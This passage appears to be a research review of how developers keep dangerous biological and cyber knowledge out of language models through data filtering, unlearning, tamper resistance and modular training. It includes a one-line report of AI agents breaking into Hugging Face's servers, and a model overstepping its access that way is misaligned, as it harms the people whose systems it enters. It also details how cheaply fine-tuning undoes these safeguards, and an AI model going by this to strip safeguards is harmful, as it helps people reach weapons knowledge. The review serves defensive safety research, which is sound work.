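But 10,000 steps of fine-tuning are cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the same experiment to estimate the cost of reversing the filter. They put a single run at about ten hours on one high-end chip, or roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of suitable text, and note that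 the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for expert-written questions, and the fine-tuning text consisted of published papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that no one understands well how much effort it takes to assemble text that would teach a model something truly dangerous.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that predict the missing parts of protein sequences, much as language models predict words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect on larger models, but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest model and less for the smaller ones, amounts almost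 anyone could afford. The researchers already had the right data, so their result shows how little protection filtering provides once someone has that data.

At these prices, computing costs won't deter a skilled person from restoring the knowledge in an open-weight model and sharing the result with novices. With a closed-weight model, this would be possible only if the developer offered fine-tuning as a service.

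### Filtering words instead of documents

If a long article about cheese contains two sentences on sourdough, a document filter has to either delete the whole article or keep those sentences, and a model can learn from surprisingly short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English web pages it was trained on.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) test two methods of filtering individual tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but training skips them when adjusting the weights, so the model never practises predicting them. This keeps the text coherent, but the model may learn something from the flagged tokens while predicting the words around them. Token removal uses the same masking and also replaces each flagged token with a blank placeholder. This prevents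 the model from learning from the flagged tokens as context, but leaves gaps in the text.

Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous capability, so medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge. Medicine was the forget set, the knowledge a method tries to keep out of a model. Biology was the most closely related part of the retain set, the knowledge the method tries to preserve. Medicine is a sensible but imperfect stand-in, because it makes up a large part of the web, while detailed knowledge of weapons is rare and specialised.

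For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest token-filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and no worse on other subjects. They answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

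### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of filtering as a slowdown in computation. They first measure a filtered model's loss on medical text, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts that text. For unfiltered models, this loss falls along a regular curve as training computation increases. From the curve they read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss L as the filtered one:

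slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered, at the same L)

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones.

The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than it looks. Under the usual rule for training such models, computation grows with the square of model size, so the largest model took about 900 times as much as the smallest. A ratio of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model trained. The measure also favours token filtering, because filtering directly reduces the model's practice at predicting medical words. The exam results don't have this bias, and they support the same conclusion.

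Rathi and Radford separately tested how hard the filter is to undo, which the slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many. By this measure, token removal was about nine times as durable as document filtering, whereas their slowdown figures differ by a factor of more than 200.

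### Training against the topic

Even a good filter leaves some relevant text behind, and a model can pick up a fair amount of medicine from general biology. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the deleted documents to counteract this. They removed the most medical documents, which held a fifth of the corpus's tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one that adjusted the weights to make text from the most medical of the deleted documents less probable.

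They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each filtered model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1 billion parameters, the model with document filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, the one with token filtering 230,000, and the one with DETER 2.09 million. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at 1 billion. DETER barely affected the model's predictions of general text. It reduced performance on biology somewhat more than document filtering alone did, but less than token filtering did.

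Two million tokens is still only 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data, and every model in the study recovered fully by this measure. When Glarou and Jaggi used medical exam questions instead, the token-filtered models had caught up with the DETER models by the end of fine-tuning.

The 100,000 tokens that undid document filtering here are not directly comparable to the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the measures, topics and model sizes differed. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions about them. Neither number reliably indicates how long a filter for dangerous knowledge would last in a large model.

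O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filter by teaching the model falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the excluded papers with incorrect content and added the results to the annealing stage. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

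### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but has no effect on what someone pastes into the conversation. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of the excluded papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, which is the main reason for combining it with filtering. No combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

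The researchers point out that a model probably helps little in such cases, since a person who has the text can read it without the model. This argument is convincing for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for a long technical paper that a novice can find but not follow, because a filtered model retains general knowledge of biology and may be able to explain the paper. Many current assistants can also search the web, so the user doesn't need to find the paper. Filtering therefore seems to protect best against misuse of knowledge that is hard to find, and less well when the knowledge is public but hard to understand, which is where novices most need help. None of these experiments measured what people could do with a filtered model.

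This weakness can be useful in a closed-weight model, because the developer could restore the missing knowledge for vetted users by giving the model access to a restricted library.

### Bad labels and lost science

How well a filter works depends on how accurately documents are labelled. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic compared several ways of labelling documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first tested the classifiers on artificial documents written by a language model. A large model that followed written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

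The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used it only to double-check what the small one had flagged. This two-step filter was meant to reduce knowledge of weapons, but models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked. Chen and colleagues suspect the two-step filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A classifier's test score is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter, and the only sure check is to train a model on the filtered data.

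Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 per cent reduction because guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. The absolute drop was less than three points, and the model knew little about the subject even without filtering. At this setting, the researchers found no significant loss on any harmless test. Stricter settings mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. The study left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

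Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping some labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging anything even slightly suspicious, because a large enough model can relearn most of the neighbouring science from the text that remains. But every model trained this way did somewhat worse in all areas. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that larger models learn more from the few dangerous passages the filter misses. Their experiments, which stop at 1.8 billion parameters, can't rule this out.

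*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping all the training data, so that neighbouring science isn't lost, and putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence during a further round of pretraining. The marker is meant to teach the model to keep hazardous content separate from the rest. This avoids gaps in the model's knowledge but gives up the main advantage of filtering, because the model still has the hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to tagging methods in general, since a jailbreak might extract that knowledge.

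### Refusing an unfamiliar topic

A model trained without data on a topic might also fail to recognise requests it should refuse. It would then give confident but wrong answers to everyone who asked, including people with legitimate questions.

To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tried them on new questions. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and hardly ever refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. They think token removal helps because the model only has to tell words it has practised from words it hasn't, which is easier than judging whether a familiar topic is harmful.

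If that is right, such a model should have difficulty telling one forbidden topic from another. Rathi and Radford found that neurology was harder to distinguish from infectious disease using the internal signals of filtered models than those of an unfiltered one. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would find it hard to allow one branch and forbid another.

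### Knowledge and manners

Developers also filter training data to change how a model behaves, for example to make it less abusive. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a filter for unsafe web text with three other measures. They rewrote unsafe passages in a safer context, added artificial documents that showed refusals and the moral reasons for them, and tagged harmful text so that they could steer the finished model away from it. Together, the four measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent without hurting general performance.

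Most of that programme teaches the model what to do rather than withholding material from it, and filtering alone seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini's team and another group both found that models trained on cleaned data were sometimes easier to attack than models that had seen the bad material, even after both kinds had safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

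They suggest that the difference lies in how much a model has to know. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no particular facts, so deleting rude pages wouldn't make a model polite. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, though it fits the results so far. It implies that success in filtering out toxic language is weak evidence that a developer can filter out dangerous knowledge, and vice versa.

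### What developers disclose

Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, mentioned in 2025 that they filter harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how they had filtered it, how much they had filtered, or how they had checked that it worked. Anthropic's study gives more detail, but it concerns experimental models described only as "medium" in size, not a released product.

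Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar material from the training data, but left filters for specific harms to future models. Beam's main safeguard against misuse of dangerous knowledge is therefore refusal training, which is the easiest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. Reflection AI judges the added risk to be limited because comparable open-weight models are already available.

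There seems to be no public test of filtering for dangerous knowledge in a model anywhere near the frontier. The largest language models of known size in these experiments are those in *Deep Ignorance*, and Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters. Among small models, filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones, which is encouraging. But a frontier model might work out much of the missing material from the general science it keeps, which small models can't do. To measure a filter's effect properly, a developer has to train the same model a second time without it. O'Brien and colleagues could do this because all their pretraining fitted within a contract worth $476,000, but a second full training run would be enormously expensive for a frontier developer.

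## Removing knowledge after training, and whether it stays removed

Training data has to be filtered before pretraining, so filtering cannot help a developer who discovers that a finished model knows too much about a dangerous subject. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from the finished model's weights, and is cheaper than training a new model without the pages that contain it.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. Ordinary training makes each next word of a text more probable, so reversing it on sourdough recipes makes their next words less probable. But those words also occur in many other texts, and *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, warns that the technique can wreck a model's general abilities. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues tried one such method, LLMU, on the model Zephyr-7B. The model's score on a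 conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00, while its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology questions O'Brien and colleagues also used, fell only from 63.7 to 59.5 per cent.

### Pushing activations off course

Li and colleagues propose representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that acts on a model's internal activations instead of its output. Activations are the lists of thousands of numbers, one list per token, that each layer of a language model produces and passes to the next. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for text on the unwanted topic and normal ones for everything else.

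Before training starts, the researchers draw a random direction u, a list of numbers with an overall length of 1, and keep it fixed from then on. Training then reduces the sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c × u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

Here h(t) stands for the activations that the model being trained produces for token t at one chosen layer, h₀(t) for those of the original model, and ‖ ‖² for the squared distance.

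The first term is small when every token of the forget set produces nearly the same activations, c × u. If the forget set is about sourdough, the later layers then receive the same signal for flour as for water and can't distinguish the two. The number c sets the size of that signal, which Li and colleagues make larger than normal because their experiments suggested that later layers process oversized activations poorly. The second term is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before, and α sets the weight of this term.

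The forget set for biology consisted of papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, but not the questions themselves. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology texts, but found that a retain set too similar to the forget set taught the model some of the unwanted knowledge again.

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam, fell by only one point. On Yi-34B, a larger model, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent and MMLU accuracy by two points. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B did about as well on these as on the public ones before and after unlearning, so the public test seems a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

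The small drop in the MMLU average hides larger losses in subjects close to the removed knowledge. The models kept their college biology and computer science but lost much of their introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for pushing activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in those activations. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry, because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the damage.

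In cybersecurity, they warn, unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the staff's reverse engineering as an attack. An open-weight model with its knowledge of attacks fully removed would have been little help.

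### Turning activations at a right angle

Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, also disturbs activations, but it doesn't choose where they should go. It makes the activations on harmful text orthogonal to those that the original model produced for the same text. Two lists of numbers a and b are orthogonal, or at right angles, if

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + … = 0

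In three dimensions, the directions at right angles to a given one fill a whole plane. In thousands of dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to a given one. Circuit breaking therefore lets the model garble a sourdough recipe in many different ways, as long as the result no longer resembles the original signal, whereas RMU sends every such recipe to the same point.

Both methods require the model to react to sourdough in some way to garble it. Further training might therefore restore the original behaviour by weakening that reaction, without teaching the model anything about bread.

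### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presents a method meant to make unlearning survive such training, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning, simulates attacks on it, and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail.

Each rehearsal has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well the attacked copy handles the forbidden topic and changes the original weights so that the next attacked copy will do worse. The researchers repeated this 750 times. If θ stands for the model's weights, training looks for the θ that minimises

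λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the model remains bad at the topic after the attack. L_retain is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and its activations stay close to what they were before. The two λs set the balance between these terms.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the attacked copy 64 steps later may be too demanding for a large model. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate this by treating the attack as if it shifted the weights by a fixed amount. They work out which adjustment would make the attacked copy worse and apply it to the original.

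The definition of "worse" mattered a lot. When L_TR rewarded large prediction errors, the copy made enormous errors during the first few steps of the attack and then recovered, so an attacker would only have had to continue the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success when they rewarded uncertainty, meaning that the copy spread its probability evenly over many possible next tokens. By the end of training, the copy did this at all 64 steps.

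### How to measure durability

To test whether unlearning lasts, researchers fine-tune the model and check whether its accuracy on the forgotten topic returns. They usually report durability as the number of fine-tuning steps this takes. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusal training fails within a few steps, while TAR resists hundreds.

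Step counts from different studies are only roughly comparable, because steps can differ in how much text they contain and in the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, each step covered about 30,000 tokens. An attack with the same number of steps but a tenth of the text per step would be much weaker.

The choice of fine-tuning text also matters. Fine-tuning on papers about the forbidden topic imitates an attacker who has such papers, while using harmless text shows whether the safeguard survives ordinary customisation and whether someone without dangerous material could remove it. A fair test must also check that the model is still useful because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could make a model very resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with noise.

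Several versions of Llama-3-8B were attacked in 26 ways, for 500 steps by default. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, averaged over all attacks, and accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU.

| Method | Unrelated subjects, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
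| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

On average, the attacks on the RMU model recovered 86 per cent of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Attacked RMU models also came within two points of the original model's accuracy in chemistry and within about four in cybersecurity. In a separate test of refusals, the researchers fine-tuned each model in five ways and then tried to jailbreak it. The jailbreaks worked on the circuit-broken model 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training, so circuit breaking gave no added protection once someone had tampered with the weights. TAR did only somewhat better, at 63.9 per cent.

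For knowledge, TAR has a large lead, but it also does a lot of damage to the model's other abilities. The biosecurity version lost 12.6 points on subjects unrelated to biosecurity, which is 30 per cent of its margin over guessing. Few developers would release a model with that much damage if their competitors didn't have to. Filtering left general ability almost unchanged in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

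The average of 35.2 per cent also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Most of the 26 attacks left the TAR model close to guessing, but some that changed only a small set of added weights or used unfamiliar learning rates were more successful. The average would have been about 35 per cent even if four attacks had fully restored the knowledge and the other 22 had failed completely.

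Tamirisa and colleagues added some of the attacks because these had broken earlier versions of TAR, and then improved the method until it withstood them. That is sensible engineering, but it also favours TAR in the test and makes success against those attacks less informative about new ones. The limit of 500 steps is low, too. The researchers justify a limit by saying that someone who could afford a large part of the original training could train a model without safeguards. But 500 steps of fine-tuning cost a tiny fraction of that, and the attackers who matter are those who can afford more than 500 steps but not a large part of the original training.

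### Hidden or learned again

Suppose a model is trained to unlearn what it knows about sourdough, but after 200 steps of fine-tuning on recipes it can explain sourdough again. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights and fine-tuning made it usable again, or unlearning may have removed it and the model learned it again from the recipes.

To restore knowledge that has been removed from a model, an attacker has to find text that contains it. If the knowledge is only hidden, training the model on a small sample of it may bring back the rest, including facts the attacker has never seen.

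Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They divided the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, chosen so that no one could guess the second from the first. Then they fine-tuned the model on the first group and tested it on the second. In the sourdough example, this means teaching the model about flour again and asking it about oven temperatures. If the model had lost the knowledge, relearning the facts about flour wouldn't help it answer.

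Fine-tuning on the first group recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy that the models had shown on the second before unlearning. This is strong evidence that the methods then in use mostly hid knowledge. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that some durability tests are too generous, because unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts through fine-tuning shortly beforehand than when it learned them in pretraining. Researchers who test with invented facts have to fine-tune the model on them first, since no pretrained model knows them, but dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining.

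Circuit breaking also seems to hide knowledge rather than remove it. O'Brien and colleagues undid it by training the model on Wikipedia text that couldn't have taught it the biology it seemed to lack.

Li and colleagues found evidence that seemed to favour real removal. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out the right answer to a question from the model's activations. After RMU, the probe did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. They concluded that RMU does more than mask knowledge superficially, but conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. The probe result is compatible with obfuscation, because a probe depends on the activations, which RMU garbles. The weights of all the other layers are unchanged, so the model can probably use the knowledge stored in them again once the activations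 return to normal.

### Copying the model into a fresh one

If unlearning leaves knowledge behind in a model's weights, a developer could discard those weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a 2025 paper, tests this idea. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the student learns to assign the same probabilities to possible next tokens as the teacher does, regardless of which token actually comes next.

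In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a student model starts with random weights and learns to copy a teacher that has been through RMU or one of two other unlearning methods. The student trains on all of the original model's training text, including text on the unwanted topic, but the teacher predicts badly on that topic, so the student has little to learn about it. Any knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't show in its output is not passed on.

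The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, with one set of models trained on Korean and English and another on English and arithmetic. The researchers compared how fast three models relearned the missing skill: the teacher, the student, and a model that had never seen the relevant text. The third model was a baseline for learning the skill with no hidden knowledge to recover, much like the control in Jain and colleagues' experiment with plot twists. Distillation made the unlearning more robust.

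Distillation is the most promising of the newer approaches because it addresses the reason that removed knowledge returns. It is also expensive, since in these experiments the student took as many training steps as the original model had, so the developer paid for pretraining twice. Its main advantage over filtering the data and starting again is that the developer doesn't have to find every page on the topic, because a sample is enough to make the teacher forget. As with filtering, anyone who has suitable text can still teach the knowledge to the student.

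Researchers also test newer methods with more than questions. *K-Bench* examines thirteen methods in models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. It criticises methods that change the weights for relying on the assumption that a model has forgotten a topic if it fails a set of questions about it. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by altering its activations or corrupting the request. This preserves the model's general abilities but may suppress only the visible answer. Anyone running an open-weight model could also leave this step out.

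### How safeguards on public models fare

Research on unlearning has had little visible effect on the models people can download. A team from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models and successfully tampered with the safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 study of open-weight models and biological risk. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and she considers it within reach of many capable actors. Guerra gave no figures for how close the models came or how much the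 tampering cost. She described tamper-resistant safeguards as the ideal, but said it was unclear whether anyone would ever achieve them.

Developers rarely check for these risks thoroughly before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

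### Downloading an altered copy

A novice can benefit from any of this without knowing what an activation is. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed. A novice can find one with a search and run it on a suitable computer, whether owned or rented.

This changes what a durability test means for novices, who don't have to do the tampering themselves. Making a safeguard ten times more durable would still hinder them if no one then bothered to remove it, or if the only people able to remove it would never share the result. Otherwise, it would delay the first altered copy but make later copies no harder to get.

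Novices may also come to rely less on model copies that other people have altered. The forum post on tamper resistance argues that a capable AI agent could do the technical work of removing a safeguard, which would leave cost as the main obstacle. A novice could then use one altered model to remove the safeguards from another.

Developers can't count on tampering to damage a model enough to prevent misuse. Tampering can make a model's answers less reliable, but in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the RMU models regained most of their accuracy.

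Having such a model is also very different from carrying out an attack. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026) describes a report by the organisation Crimson Flare, which warns that altered open-weight models could make it easier for malicious people to get sensitive knowledge. But the newspaper notes that the report doesn't show that an inexperienced person could build a working weapon with AI alone, which would still take practical skill and equipment. Guerra likewise calls getting information out of a model one small step on a long path. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor, though not a state with a weapons programme.

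Unlearning is more promising in closed-weight models, because most users can only send them prompts. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two questions it had refused, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. On the original model, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. After RMU, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours on a powerful chip. Two questions are a very small sample, but a novice has far weaker tools than this search.

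If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply RMU again after each customer's training and before anyone uses the result. Li and colleagues designed the method with this in mind, and didn't intend it to withstand fine-tuning after unlearning. They suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer would then have to maintain two versions of the model, or more if virologists should get the biology knowledge without the knowledge of cyberattacks.

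## Building models whose capabilities can be switched on for some users

Vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and deleting it from a model takes it away from these researchers as well as from novices. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe training a separate model for each kind of user as the gold standard, but note that making five versions by filtering the training data takes five pretraining runs.

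Several research groups have tried to get the same result from a single model. They train it to store its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate part, which the developer can switch on for some users and off for the rest.

### Choosing where a model learns

Ordinary pretraining spreads what a model learns across its weights. After each batch of text, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which gives the size and direction of the adjustment to each weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) applies a mask that blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the text. When the model trains on a page about sourdough, for example, it uses all its weights to process the page, but the procedure adjusts only a chosen few. The developer can delete those few after training.

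Suppose a model has just two blocks of weights, a shared block containing one weight, a, and a sourdough block containing one weight, b. Its answer to a question about sourdough is a + b, the right answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. Each page on sourdough changes them as follows:

a ← a + m × ½ × (1 − a − b)

b ← b + ½ × (1 − a − b)

Here m is the mask. In ordinary training m is 1, and one page moves both weights to ½. The model answers correctly, but deleting the sourdough block would leave an answer of ½, because half the knowledge went into the shared block. If m is 0, a stays at 0 while b rises to ½, ¾ and ⅞ over three pages. Deleting the sourdough block then leaves an answer of 0.

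The mask works only on labelled pages. If a fourth page on sourdough is unlabelled, m is 1 for that page. But the model's answer is already ⅞, so there is little left to learn, and the shared block gains only 1/16. A filter with the same labels would have deleted the first three pages. The model would then have trained on the fourth with both weights still at 0 and learned the whole answer from that one page.

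Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part handles a subject well, related text produces only small errors, so training does little to teach the rest of the model the same subject. The order of the pages matters, though, because the shared block would have ended up with half the answer if the unlabelled page had come first.

Absorption also extends to related topics. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed learning about the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the mask did not apply to them.

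### Virology in a few hundred neurons

Cloud and colleagues then tried to isolate knowledge of virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of its first eight layers.

Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.687 on a collection of biology papers and by 1.939 on general web text. The researchers repaired some of the damage with 32 training steps on web text. Then they imitated an attacker by training the model for 20 steps on two examples from the biology collection. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on the biology papers, but only 0.032 above it on web text.

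Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A rise of 0.182 means that p typically fell by about 17 per cent, and a rise of 0.032 that it fell by about 3 per cent. The rise on the biology papers was almost as large, at 0.171, when the researchers ignored the 20 chosen tokens, so the deletion affected more than those words. The experiment shows that a few labelled words can concentrate a subject in a small part of a model. The model may not have lost the subject after the deletion, though, since someone could still learn a lot of virology from a model that predicts virology papers 17 per cent less confidently.

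### Text that nobody labelled

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some neurons and attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) for the sensitive subject. Text labelled as sensitive adjusts only the reserved weights. For some of the harmless text, the training procedure switches those weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text, which may include unnoticed sensitive pages, trains the whole model as usual.

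They first tested the method by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so 144 million tokens of Spanish went through ordinary training. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the shared weights, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. It was also lower in larger models, although the largest one compared had only 64 million parameters.

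The researchers also looked at which weights in a trained model would change if it were trained further on unlabelled text. Spanish text mostly affected the reserved weights, as absorption predicts.

The second test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The labels covered whole articles, so biology in articles on medicine or chemistry remained unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the results as lost training computation, so 38 per cent means that an ordinary model could have predicted the subject equally well with 38 per cent less.

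| Subject | Selective masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, the subject to remove | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter did. Its effect on general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5 per cent of the training computation (the paper also gives 6 per cent). The filtered models gained general knowledge because they trained on more general text in place of the deleted articles.

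Restoring the model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the broad filter and seven times as many as for RMU, the unlearning method that redirects the model's activations.

These figures describe the model after deletion, which the public would use. Vaccine researchers would use the complete model, which had learned biology badly under the strict mask. It predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computation. Labelled biology articles had never adjusted most of its weights. Looser masks, which let these articles adjust some of the shared weights, improved the complete model a lot, and deletion still removed biology knowledge effectively.

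### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues designed their method, published in July 2026, to produce many versions from one training run. In each layer, they add several small modules to the main block of neurons, which they call the core. If h is the layer's input, C the core and M₁, M₂ and so on the modules, the output is

C(h) + s₁ × M₁(h) + s₂ × M₂(h) + …

Each s is a switch, set to 1 for users who may have that subject and 0 for everyone else.

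During training, each batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module together, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiment, the core learned from about half of these batches, a compromise that improves the complete model but teaches the core some virology. The procedure also switched on a random module for about a fifth of the general batches, so that the core would work with or without a module.

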